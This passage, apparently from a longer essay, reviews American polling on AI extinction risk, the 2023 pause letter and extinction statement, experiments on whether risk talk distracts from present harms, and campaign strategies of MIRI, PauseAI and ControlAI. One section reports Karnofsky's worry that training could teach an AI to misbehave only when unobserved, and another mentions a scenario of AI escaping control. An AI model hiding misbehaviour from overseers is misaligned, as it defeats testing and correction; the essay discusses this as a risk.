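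They described "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks, and asked people to suppose that someone could develop it one day. The question, as printed in GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*, was how positive or negative its overall impact on humanity would be in the long run. The answers were:

| Expected impact | Share of American adults |
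|---|---|
| Extremely good | 5% |
| On balance good | 21% |
| More or less neutral | 21% |
| On balance bad | 22% |
| Extremely bad, possibly human extinction | 12% |
| Don't know | 18% |

The 12% is the share of people who expected an outcome that bad, and some of them may have been thinking of a terrible future that humanity survives. It is easily confused with the 9% from a 2016 survey of AI researchers, which is the average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome. The researchers gave an extremely good outcome 27%, so they were more hopeful overall than the public. They also expected high-level machine intelligence to take longer. The median American in the GovAI survey gave it a 54% chance of arriving by 2028, while the researchers gave a somewhat stricter version a 50% chance by 2061.

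In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 25% of women supported developing high-level machine intelligence, compared with 39% of men. This was evidence against the common jibe that fear of advanced AI was mainly a male concern, which the psychologist Steven Pinker and the scholar Kate Crawford had each suggested for different reasons.

Respondents still did not treat AI as a priority. Each rated the likelihood and impact of five dangers drawn from a list of 15, and harm from AI within ten years ranked among the less likely and less serious, along with synthetic biology. They expected surveillance, fake content online and cyberattacks to affect people soonest. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that Americans may not have seen AI as a major global risk, or may have expected its worst harms to be more than ten years away. Zhang and Dafoe thought the gap between experts and the public made AI risk a good subject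 for public education.

The survey also included a small test of famous warnings. All respondents read that the United States and China were starting an AI arms race. One group then read that this could lead to catastrophic accidents, along with Hawking's warning that AI "could be the worst event in the history of our civilization". About 51% of that group agreed that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, compared with 48% of those who read only the first statement. The margin of error on that difference is about six points, so Hawking's words may have had no effect. Another group read the same text with a quotation from Musk about a third world war, and its support for spending more on military AI fell slightly, from 49% to 46%.

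## The public warnings of 2023 and the first wave of polls

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January it had more than 100 million users, according to Murray (2023). In February, a Microsoft chatbot told a journalist that he was really in love with it and should leave his wife. People who wanted to warn the public about AI had long relied on films and thought experiments, but now anyone with a browser could talk to a machine that answered in fluent English. Between late March and the end of May 2023, scientists and campaigners issued warnings that reached far more people than earlier ones had.

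### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter dated 22 March and published a week later. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit.

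The letter's signatories asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", alongside questions about propaganda and lost jobs, but they did not use the word "extinction". They also asked for new regulators, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks to help people recognize AI-generated material.

Business Insider counted 1,125 signatures in the first days, including those of Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, also signed. The total had passed 31,000 by 2026. But some of the early signatures were fake, including those of China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the institute then began verifying new signatories.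 It also notes that Musk's foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021. No leading laboratory announced a pause.

### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. On 29 March, the day the letter became public, TIME published an article in which he wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He proposed an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the largest computer clusters, track every specialized chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the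 others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

Yudkowsky's proposals for a falling cap and airstrikes were meant to answer his earlier objection to Bill Joy, that cheaper computers would undermine any ban. He had also changed his mind about keeping the subject from the public. Friends told him that people outside the industry reacted to the danger by saying "maybe we should not build AGI, then". He called this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years.

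In the two days after publication, he added clarifications, writing that he had not proposed a nuclear first strike, only a willingness to risk retaliation from a nuclear power whose datacenter had been bombed. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers disagreed about whether the article would do more harm than good. One expected advocates to lose credibility with people who sympathized with alignment research but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. Another sent the article to four friends outside the field. The first could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but thought it made sense to slow down if experts took the possibility seriously. The second wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought.

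Four friends of one reader are very weak evidence about the public, but the first friend's reply is interesting because it relied on who was worried rather than on their reasons. A reporter also raised the article at a White House briefing, where the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, laughed at the idea of extinction from AI.

### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May, the New York Times published an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, then 75, said he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Fortune (2023) reports that he regretted his life's work but consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. He thought Google had behaved responsibly. One of his main concerns was the misuse of AI by "bad actors", which he saw no way to stop. He also feared misinformation and, eventually, a threat to humanity.

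Two days later, Hinton said his age was part of the reason for leaving, as Brown reports for MIT's business school. He had also changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. He no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years or more away.

Hinton had not signed the pause letter and made no demand when he left Google, but he lent his reputation to the warnings. The Associated Press' *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's dangers* (2023) called sounding the alarm about AI "a popular pastime" among people as different as Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the 99-year-old Henry Kissinger, but noted that insiders' concerns attracted particular attention. Hinton had helped to invent the technology, so critics could hardly say that he didn't understand it.

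### The one-sentence statement

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. Its signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other risks to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, nor did any of Meta's leaders. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

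The statement does not propose any policy, so people who disagreed about a pause could sign it, including executives who had no intention of pausing. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the center said that it can be "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks and that it wanted to overcome this obstacle. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organizers said they hoped to bring the danger further into the Overton window. The statement suited that aim because it let everyone, including researchers who had kept quiet for fear of ridicule, see that hundreds of people in the field were willing to put their names to this worry.

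Politicians responded quickly, but neither the British nor the American government ordered a pause. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". That November he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The Center for AI Safety told its newsletter readers that the White House had stopped laughing, citing a new federal research plan that called for work on "existential risk" from AGI. But the White House had published that plan a week before the statement, so the statement cannot have caused it. The earlier warnings might have influenced the plan, or officials might have taken up the subject on their own after trying ChatGPT.

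### What the pollsters found

Monmouth University had repeated its 2015 question about AI and human existence between 26 and 30 January 2023, before any of these warnings. Of the 805 American adults it telephoned, 55% were very or somewhat worried, up from 44% in 2015. The "very worried" share rose from 16% to 25%. The new poll's margin of error was 5.7 points, and the margin for the change since 2015 was somewhat larger, so chance is unlikely to explain the 11-point rise. By then 60% of respondents had heard of products such as ChatGPT. But the polls were eight years apart, and people who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as those who had heard little, so the rise may have had causes other than these products. Views on whether AI would do more good than harm had barely changed.

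On 3 April, five days after the pause letter became public, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might cause "the end of the human race on Earth". It found that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, 46% in all. Readers objected that the earlier questions might have frightened people. One of those questions asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and another quoted the pause letter's phrase about "profound risks to society and humanity".

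YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. It dropped the question about intelligence and asked about a pause only after asking about extinction. It also began by asking about the end of humanity from any cause, listed eight possible causes besides AI, and let people say that AI could not possibly end the human race, which 10% did. This time 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, again 46% in all, so the earlier questions had evidently not produced the result.

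Both versions still named the danger, and YouGov found signs that this affected the answers. Before mentioning any cause, it asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. More people were concerned about AI (46%) and nuclear weapons (66%) ending the human race, although each is only one way that could happen. YouGov compared this to the mistake forecasters make when they judge a detailed story more likely than a simple one. AI came fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change, and just ahead of an act of God.

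Other pollsters asked different questions and got figures that seem hard to reconcile. Reuters and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 4,415 adults in May, and Reuters published the result as *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say*. In July, the AI Policy Institute, a new think tank that campaigns for caution, commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters. *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* reported that 76% of them believed AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. But in April, Rethink Priorities had asked 2,444 adults to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, and it estimated that only 4% of Americans would pick AI.

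| Pollster and month in 2023 | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University, January | 805 adults, by telephone | How worried are you that AI could threaten humanity's existence? | 55% very or somewhat |
| YouGov, April | 20,810 adults, then 1,000 citizens, online | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 46% very or somewhat, both times |
| Rethink Priorities, April | 2,444 adults, online | Which cause of extinction is most likely? | 4% AI |
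| Reuters/Ipsos, May | 4,415 adults, online | Could AI's effects put humankind's future at risk? | 61% agree |
| AI Policy Institute, July | 1,001 voters, online | How concerned are you about AI as a threat to humanity's existence? | 76% extremely, very or somewhat |

(The questions in the table are shortened.)

### Why 46%, 61%, 76% and 4% can all be correct

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 6% chance that nuclear war will end humanity and a 5% chance that AI will. She is somewhat concerned about AI, so YouGov counts her in its 46%, and the same answer is enough to put her in the 76%. She also agrees that AI could put humankind's future at risk, so she is in the 61%. But if Rethink Priorities asks her for the single most likely cause, she chooses nuclear war, as an estimated 42% of Americans would. Rethink Priorities pointed out in a reply to a reader that many people might rank AI second,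 which a question that allows only one answer would not show.

The 61% comes from a much weaker claim than the 46%. Respondents only had to agree that AI's uncontrollable effects *could* be harmful enough to put humankind's future at risk, which would include a ruined civilization as well as extinction. The agree-or-disagree format probably raised the figure too. Another 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure, according to Daily Sabah, and 70% of 2020 Donald Trump voters agreed, compared with 60% of Joe Biden voters. Others dropped the "could" when they repeated the figure. The Center for AI Safety, for example, wrote in its press release that 61% of Americans "believe AI threatens humanity's future".

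The 76% depends on how the pollster counted the answers. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list updated until January 2024, shows that 24% of the institute's respondents were extremely concerned, 19% very concerned, 33% somewhat concerned and 18% not concerned at all. The institute counted three of these four levels as concern, whereas YouGov had offered two levels of concern and two of little or none. Counting only the top two answers would have given 43%. The institute's announcement also described people who were concerned about a threat as believing in one.

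Numerical estimates also depended on the answer format. The polling company Public First gave people six options for the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a hundred years, and the median answer was 1%. In June, Rethink Priorities let 2,407 adults give any percentage for the chance of this happening by 2100. It estimated a median of 15% and a mean of 26% for the American public, but the most common answer was about 1%, so accurate reports of the same poll could give very different figures. It also estimated that 13% of people would say there was no chance.

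Polls that used the same wording gave more similar results. Rethink Priorities found that 59% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, and YouGov found 55% in June. The AI Policy Institute found 70%, but it polled voters rather than all adults. Support for a six-month pause ranged from 51% in Rethink Priorities' poll, which mentioned technology leaders on both sides, to 69% in YouGov's first poll. YouGov then tested three wordings on random thirds of its second sample, got 57%, 61% and 60%, and concluded that wording had little effect. However, the wording that got 61% had got 69% about a week earlier. The question order and the news had both changed since then, and either could explain the drop.

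### Concern that stayed in the background

Few people thought much about AI unless a pollster asked. Rethink Priorities found in April that 72% of respondents worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all in their daily lives. When Fox News asked voters about 16 issues, 56% were concerned about AI, which ranked thirteenth. The AI Policy Institute acknowledged that AI was less salient than other political issues.

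Rethink Priorities also tried to find out whether people were hiding their fears. It asked respondents to guess what percentage of Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, but only 9% said they thought so themselves. People who are embarrassed by a belief may still attribute it to others, so some respondents may have hidden their own worry. But they may instead have overestimated how worried other people were, and the results fit either explanation.

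The polls show little sign that the warnings increased reported concern. When YouGov repeated its extinction question to 1,989 adults on 20 November, 43% were concerned, slightly fewer than in April. Support for a six-month pause was 58% in April, 56% in June and 58% in August. The share of people who worried little or not at all in daily life fell by only a few points between Rethink Priorities' April and June polls. YouGov's series began after the pause letter, so it would have missed an immediate jump. These questions also measured concern, whereas the Existential Risk Observatory was tracking how many people thought of AI unprompted.

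The polls also differed on which age group was more worried. In January, Monmouth found more worry among people over 55 (61%) than among those under 35 (46%). In April, YouGov found the reverse, with 60% of adults under 30 concerned and 30% of those 65 and older. Opinion is unlikely to have reversed in ten weeks. Monmouth polled by telephone and YouGov used an online panel, and their findings about young people had also differed in 2014 and 2015, so the difference probably has more to do with whom each method reaches.

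### The objection that extinction distracts from present harms

The pause letter's first footnote cites "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. On 31 March, the paper's four listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, rejected the letter. They agreed with some of its proposals, including watermarks, which they had recommended themselves. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and steered the discussion toward imagined "powerful digital minds", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they argued that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it.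 They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

Carrico had made a similar charge against transhumanists in 2007, but now heads of government were listening to the warnings. In June 2023, an editorial in Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply, notes that the subject had already come up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. The House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears of an apocalypse must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that fear of extinction reflects the priorities of wealthy countries, while misinformation is already doing damage in places such as Kenya. Some critics went further and suspected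 that the warnings served as marketing for the companies.

The Center for AI Safety replied that the same laws could often address both kinds of harm. It endorsed proposals from the AI Now Institute, a research group concerned with present harms, to make developers legally liable for what their systems do and let people override an AI's decisions. Liability could cover both copyright infringement and assistance with chemical weapons. This answers the claim that the two causes need different laws, but legislators can still spend their limited time on one and neglect the other.

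### Testing the objection

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. They recruited all participants through the platform Prolific and balanced the samples by gender and ideology.

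Each participant was randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The fourth read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated different outcomes. In the first experiment they rated whether AI was capable of causing them, in the second how likely they were within ten years and how large their impact would be, and in the third all three.

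The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not seem to distract people from immediate harms, since ratings of AI's capability to cause those rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and did not clearly change in the third. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

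One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The larger third experiment found no such drop, so chance is a plausible explanation, but it had no British participants and could not show whether the effect was real in Britain. Together, the experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that frightened readers stop caring about bias or deepfakes.

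Critics such as Gebru and Bender were mainly worried about public debate and regulation, which these experiments did not measure. A participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten, but newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. Participants also answered right after reading a few headlines, and by 2024 even the group that read none had probably seen a year of news about AI and extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

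Evidence about institutions is harder to get because so much changed at once. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the objection into steps. Investment in AI rose and its executives became more prominent, but a critic also has to show that talk of extinction caused this and that it drew attention away from present harms. The paper grants that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could well have that effect. But it considers ChatGPT a simpler explanation for both the rise in investment and the growing concern about extinction. A researcher who compared the number of hearings, grants and front pages before and after May 2023 would face the same difficulty, since ChatGPT had given legislators and editors new reasons to think about both extinction and present harms.

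## The argument that the public must know

The warnings of 2023 brought the risk of extinction from AI to the attention of heads of government, but no leading laboratory paused. Several groups then concluded that talking to experts was not enough. MIRI changed the most. It had worked mainly on research for most of its history, and its founder had once hoped to keep the subject out of politics. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI announced that its top priority was now "broad public communication and policy change". It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

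### What campaigners wanted from the public

The reasons for telling the public changed over these years. In *Introducing the Existential Risk Observatory*, Otto Barten (2021) expected wider awareness to bring the field more talented people, money and institutes, make it more diverse, and lead people who already knew of the risk to give it a higher priority. He did not list voters pressing their governments for laws. His first target was to increase the number of articles mentioning "existential risk" in major Dutch news outlets by at least 25% by the end of March 2022. In late 2024, Barten put awareness among the American public at about 15% and called this a major reason why laws to reduce the risk did not pass, arguing that people have no reason to solve a problem they do not see.

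In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, asked ordinary readers to help. He thought very few people understood the most important ideas about AI, and that many of those who did found them too "weird" to bring up. In his view, if more people discussed the subject sensibly with their friends, others would feel freer to take it seriously. He wanted listeners to understand the problem well enough to hold their own in a detailed argument. He didn't want slogans, and he thought shouting "AI development should be illegal!" could do more harm than good. One reader complained that the post sent people to five or ten other posts for explanations of its concepts, which shows how hard it is to give that level of understanding to someone with little time.

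MIRI (2024) was much blunter in the communications strategy it published that May. It wanted to convince the major powers to shut down worldwide development of the most advanced AI, and to "shatter" the Overton window rather than shift it. Its main audience was policymakers and their staff, followed by the advisers they trust. The general public mattered because elected officials want to please their constituents. MIRI also kept talking to technical people, partly so that somebody would hold its arguments to a high standard. It left protests to others. It still wants humanity to build superintelligence once people know how to build it safely.

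Two newer groups took on the campaigning. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes drafting laws against superintelligence and then informing "every relevant person in the democratic process", from legislators and civil servants to journalists. PauseAI organizes volunteers to protest, write to politicians and explain the danger to anyone who will listen.

No campaigner sets out the case in exactly this form, but together their texts make an argument with six steps:

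1. AI companies will not stop by themselves.
2. Only governments acting together can make them stop.
3. Governments will act if voters care, or if enough people speak openly that officials feel safe doing so too.
4. Most of the public does not yet know about the danger.
5. Writing, talks and videos can inform them.
6. Informed people will ask for measures that reduce the danger.

An argument like this can fail at any step. If each step has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is

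0.8^6 ≈ 26%

Campaigners can accept a low chance of success because they think everyone's life is at stake. ControlAI presented its plan under the title *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (artificial superintelligence). Some of the gains on Barten's first list, such as more researchers, would also be worth having even if no government acted.

### Companies, treaties and blinding lasers

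PauseAI's *Theory of Change* explains that companies race because the best model can command a much higher price. It argues that people inside the laboratories tend to understand the risks but have strong incentives to make AI more capable. Karnofsky was more hopeful about voluntary restraint. He imagined that leading companies would promise not to deploy a system unless they could show it was safe. Newer companies would follow because refusing would put off potential employees and investors, and governments would later turn the promises into law. Such promises are easiest to keep while companies give up little by keeping them. OpenAI's nonprofit structure and DeepMind's agreement with Google had both given way to commercial pressure, so campaigners have some reason to doubt promises that no law enforces.

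Countries have the same incentive to race, which is why PauseAI wants an international treaty. It cites as precedents the bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. It also points out that Nvidia designs nearly all the chips for training advanced AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI argues that if any one of the three stopped, the whole industry would have to pause. A government with power over one of these companies could therefore do a lot without waiting for a treaty.

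The two treaties give mixed support to the rest of the argument. Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies depended on them, after the Red Cross and a few other organizations persuaded officials directly. Most voters had never heard of these weapons, which suggests that countries sometimes agree to a ban without any public pressure. CFCs were better known, but a handful of companies made most of them and could sell substitutes. A company that stopped developing superintelligence would have nothing comparable to sell. The treaties show that countries can agree to give up a technology, but not that they would give up one this profitable.

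### Whether officials need voters

ControlAI's record is some of the best evidence that campaigners can reach politicians without a mass movement. *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, by the originator of ControlAI's plan, reports that the group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 of them backed its campaign for binding regulation. Other policy groups had warned that politicians would not be receptive to talk of extinction. He thinks they were wrong to worry about persuasion, because lawmakers obviously care about staying alive once they know of the danger. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, ControlAI says it has met lawmakers over 300 times, and that nobody had previously explained the risk to most of them.

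Readers of the *Spectre* essay were less impressed. One counted about 35 of the House of Commons' 650 members among the 112, and doubted that any of them put an AI takeover among their five main issues. Another distinguished "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. Information might be enough to get a signature, but to pass a law like that, legislators have to accept the whole argument and defend it against opponents. ControlAI has good evidence that politicians will talk about extinction, but much less evidence that they would pass such a law without pressure from voters.

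MIRI expects ordinary legislative bargaining to leave most safety laws too weak to save anyone, so it wants officials to understand the danger for themselves. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI's British branch argues that only deep public support can overcome industry lobbying, and that somebody has to keep up the pressure long enough to have an effect.

Officials may also stay silent because everyone around them does. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a 2025 essay by its president, Nate Soares, describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark was that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied with worries "much bigger than that", including superintelligence wiping people out, starting in as little as three years. Soares concludes that people who know about the danger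 hide their beliefs from politicians who already share them, and that listeners treat a belief as shameful when the speaker seems ashamed of it.

His other evidence was the reception of his book with Yudkowsky. The two men asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials declined to comment, although some praised the book in private. Well-known people who agree to read a stranger's book are not typical, and praising a book is easier than voting for a shutdown. The private praise still fits the idea that some politicians are waiting for others to speak first.

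SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to report on safety, passed the legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A friend of Soares who had helped to draft the bill thought it was slightly too controversial and might have survived if it had been weaker. Soares thought it was too timid. He argued that politicians saw it as regulation of a normal industry because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. Barten blames low public awareness. Soares admits that the veto fits both his view and his friend's, and it also fits Barten's, so this one case settles little. Since the legislature had already passed the bill, though, greater awareness would have had to change the governor's mind.

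### Climate change and the nuclear Freeze

Climate change is a danger that nearly everyone has heard of. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, but the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. Awareness on that scale has not stopped emissions from rising, so campaigners cannot assume that it would stop AI development.

The record is better within single countries. Britain has roughly halved its greenhouse gas emissions since 1990, and its parliament passed a binding climate law in 2008 after a long public campaign. Much of the fall came from closing coal plants and losing heavy industry, so public awareness was not the only cause. Campaigners can also reply that cutting emissions affects every home, car and farm, while a halt to superintelligence would mostly affect a few companies and their suppliers. But any country's emissions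 cuts help at least a little, whereas giving up superintelligence does not make a country safer if another one builds it. An AI campaign therefore has to succeed in several countries at once.

Nuclear weapons offer a closer comparison, because people feared the weapons could end civilization and a mass movement asked governments to stop making them. In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. In June 1982 up to a million people marched in New York, and that November voters approved freeze proposals in eight of the nine states that voted on one. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding resolution in favor the next year, but the two governments never adopted a freeze. President Ronald Reagan opposed it and won 49 states in 1984 against a candidate who supported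 it.

Reagan nevertheless softened his language toward the Soviet Union in January 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition*, credits the peace movement with much of this change, arguing that protest in America and Europe pushed reluctant leaders into negotiations. The political scientist Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal*, puts more weight on Reagan's own fear of accidental war after a series of crises in late 1983. Others give most of the credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in Moscow in 1985. These accounts are partly compatible, since a president who had become afraid of nuclear war could negotiate more easily when voters wanted him to.

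On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Surveys before and after the broadcast found little change in viewers' opinions on arms policy. Most already knew that nuclear war would be terrible. Reagan had seen the film at Camp David the month before and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". The film may have affected policy more through him than through its other viewers.

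The nuclear case therefore supports a weaker claim than the one campaigners need. Public pressure probably made it harder for leaders to avoid arms talks, but the movement did not get the halt it asked for, even though large majorities supported one. Nine countries still have nuclear weapons, although Beard and Bronson observe in *A Brief History of Existential Risk* that these weapons have attracted significant academic, political and public attention.

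### Essays or events

Barten's figure of 15% supports the claim that most people do not think of AI as an extinction risk. Experiments can help show whether writing can change that, but a historical objection is that people may ignore years of essays and then change their minds in a week because something happens. Some people who work on AI policy call this a risk awareness moment, a point after which enough of the relevant people are so worried that drastic measures become possible, though not certain. It need not involve the whole public, since a frightened cabinet might be enough.

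Genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe fit this pattern. *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI* says that neither the public nor politicians cared about the technology from 1973, when scientists first put new genes into bacteria, to 1996. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably killed people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. The disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, but when shipments of American GM soybeans began to arrive later that year, protest groups that already opposed the crops had an audience that distrusted official assurances about food. By 1999 European governments had stopped approving new GM crops.

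PauseAI argues in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that the ability to turn a sudden opportunity into political change has to exist before the opportunity arrives. On this view, even though most early readers will do nothing for years, writing before a major event is useful because it recruits organizers and gives legislators a proposal to use in a crisis. The GM protests support this, since the campaigners had their demands ready when public trust collapsed.

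Waiting for an event is also risky. MIRI decided not to build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities because it thinks that by the time anyone can demonstrate the ones it fears most, "it will be too late". Karnofsky worried that early incidents could alarm people, but that further training could then make them rarer and convince everyone that the problem was solved. The training might only have taught the AI to misbehave when nobody would catch it. He compared this to professional cycling's crackdown on drugs, when Lance Armstrong seemed unusually clean because he was better at hiding his drug use. An event could therefore mislead people who had not already heard why good behavior in tests might prove little.

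### What informed people might ask for

Karnofsky also feared that people would take in only part of the message. In his example, someone wants to convince a friend that AI could be very powerful and that building it carelessly could be dangerous. The speaker starts with AI's power, because the friend won't care about the danger without first believing in that. The friend is convinced, hears little of the rest, and sets out to help the right country build AI first. Karnofsky said he had seen this happen several times, and he worried most about people in and around national security. He contrasted a "competition" frame, in which the question is who builds powerful AI first, with a "caution" frame, in which a race could make everyone lose. He thought people found the competition frame easier to understand.

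This resembles the charge that early warnings sped up AI by inspiring the founders of AI companies, except that the warnings would now prompt governments to build AI. Soares's essay contains a possible example. J.D. Vance had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control, shortly before an interviewer asked him whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if China didn't pause too, Americans might end up "enslaved" by Chinese-controlled AI. Some of Soares's friends thought this showed Vance was intent on a suicidal race. Soares was encouraged that Vance was taking the real problem seriously, though learning about the danger had not made Vance want to stop.

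Karnofsky's remedy was to tell people that a misaligned AI would threaten its own builders, so a country would gain nothing by winning the race to build one. This is a good answer to anyone who accepts that alignment is unsolved, but someone who thinks the danger is 2% and a rival's victory is likely may still prefer to race. Karnofsky also suggested explaining how an AI could develop dangerous aims, so that the concern would not sound like a film plot. A commenter warned that this could backfire too, because if writers describe one way for AI to go wrong and engineers fix it, the public may think the whole danger has passed.

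False alarms, which Hanson had warned about, are a related problem. For example, the nanotechnology war that Yudkowsky predicted never happened. Campaigners can avoid failed predictions by giving no dates and saying only what would happen if someone built a misaligned superintelligence, but their message then loses urgency, which PauseAI thinks the public lacks. ControlAI takes a greater risk of being wrong when it warns about superintelligence arriving "in the next few years".

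Worried voters could also support the wrong laws. ControlAI's earlier campaigns included one against deepfakes, AI-made images or recordings that imitate real people. A critic of the *Spectre* essay called that campaign misleading and argued that strict regulation of AI because of deepfakes would do more harm than good if there were no risk of extinction. The essay's author denied misleading anyone, but he had already concluded that such campaigns produced unclear results. European policy on GM crops shows this risk, because protesters largely won although scientific reviews have found the approved crops no riskier to eat than ordinary ones. MIRI tries to prevent this by naming the measure it wants and, in the meantime, asking governments for an "off-switch", the legal and technical ability to halt dangerous AI development if they later decide to.

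The fear that the subject will split voters by party has weaker support so far. Barten replied in 2021 that newspapers had already published many articles about existential risk, and that he had found little panic or politicization in the social media responses he checked. This is weak evidence, because people who comment on an article in The Economist are a small and unusual group, and no large campaign had yet given either party a reason to object. Soares reports that both Vance and Senator Ted Cruz had criticized AI regulation, Vance because it would protect established companies and Cruz because it would help China. These are ordinary Republican arguments about business and foreign rivals, but they could become the party's position on extinction too if its opponents took up the cause.

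One reader of ControlAI's $50 million proposal described his objection as "mistake vs conflict theory". Mistake theory holds that bad policy comes from people failing to understand a problem, so explaining it helps, while conflict theory holds that it comes from people wanting different things. ControlAI's plan relies mostly on explanation. But campaigners would have to politically defeat an investor who already understands the danger and expects to be rich before it arrives, and informed voters are useful to them mainly because they might help do that.

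### A right to know

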